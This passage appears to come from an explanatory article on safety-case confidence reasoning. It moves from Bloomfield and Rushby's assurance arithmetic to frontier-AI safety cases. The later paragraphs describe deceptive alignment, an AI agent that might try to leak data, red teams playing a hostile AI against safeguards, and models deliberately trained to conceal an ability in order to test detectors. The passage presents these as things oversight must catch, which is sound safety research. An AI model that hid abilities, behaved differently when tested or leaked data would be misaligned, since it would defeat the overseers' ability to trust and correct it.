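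Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these problems because assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound. An argument that depends on a hazard list in which assessors have 0.01% confidence would fail at that stage. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply confidence in a step by confidence in its sideclaim, so a doubtful hazard list would lower the result in proportion. They consider the division into ten claims contrived, since each smaller claim would normally rest on less evidence and deserve less confidence.

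This reply works for obvious weaknesses, but a premise can be plausible enough to pass the logical check and still be the weakest part of the case. Suppose a guarantee depends on a calculation and ten premises. Confidence is 99% in the calculation and in nine of the premises, but 80% in the tenth. If the developer enters all of these as ordinary claims and averages the confidence levels, the result is 97%. If the developer enters the ten premises as sideclaims and the doubts are independent, the result is 72%. The second figure is better because the guarantee needs every premise to hold.

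Bloomfield and Rushby agree that using numbers carelessly can suppress judgement. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals. But words can also mislead, as when people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently during planning for the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use numbers only as a supplement, mainly to compare arguments and to decide where more evidence would help most.

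Some numbers in a premise record are calculations, such as the 28% chance of seeing a collision, which any reviewer can repeat from the stated assumptions. Others are judgements, such as a 5% doubt about staff behaviour. A developer who rejects numerical degrees of belief can still report the power of every test, because power is calculated.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended safety cases to the most capable AI systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) re-examines the foundations of this work using methods from established safety engineering. Its case study covers dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing other aims.

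Outsiders can't reproduce a developer's subjective probabilities. To address this, Stephen Barrett and colleagues propose a variation on the Delphi method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). In the standard method, experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their own estimates. The variation replaces the experts with language models, which makes the exercise easy to repeat. But similar models may make the same error, so agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy.

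One of their examples is the claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires detecting every new kind of cyberattack within a day, updating the safety case within five days and taking the system offline within one more day. Their estimates for the three steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so the combined confidence is their product, about 22%. A premise record that lists only "monitor and shut down" would hide how low the combined confidence can be.

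The UK AI Security Institute has helped write outlines of safety cases that state such premises as claims needing support. In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a case for an AI agent that might try to leak data. A red team, which plays the part of a hostile AI, tests the safeguards. The argument holds only if the red team is capable enough and the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the test. In May 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a case for a system trained through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. One of its four main claims is that the system will not become much less honest during deployment.

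Both outlines therefore state a stationarity premise about the period after testing in the main argument rather than in a side box. Because the deployments are hypothetical, neither outline can report the power of a completed test. A developer with a real system could estimate power by deliberately training models to have the flaw being tested for, such as concealing an ability, and counting how often the test detects it. If the test detected the flaw in all of 20 such models, and the trials were independent, its power would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. This figure would apply only to flaws like the ones the developer planted, so the safety case would also need to argue that a flaw arising by itself would be as easy to detect.
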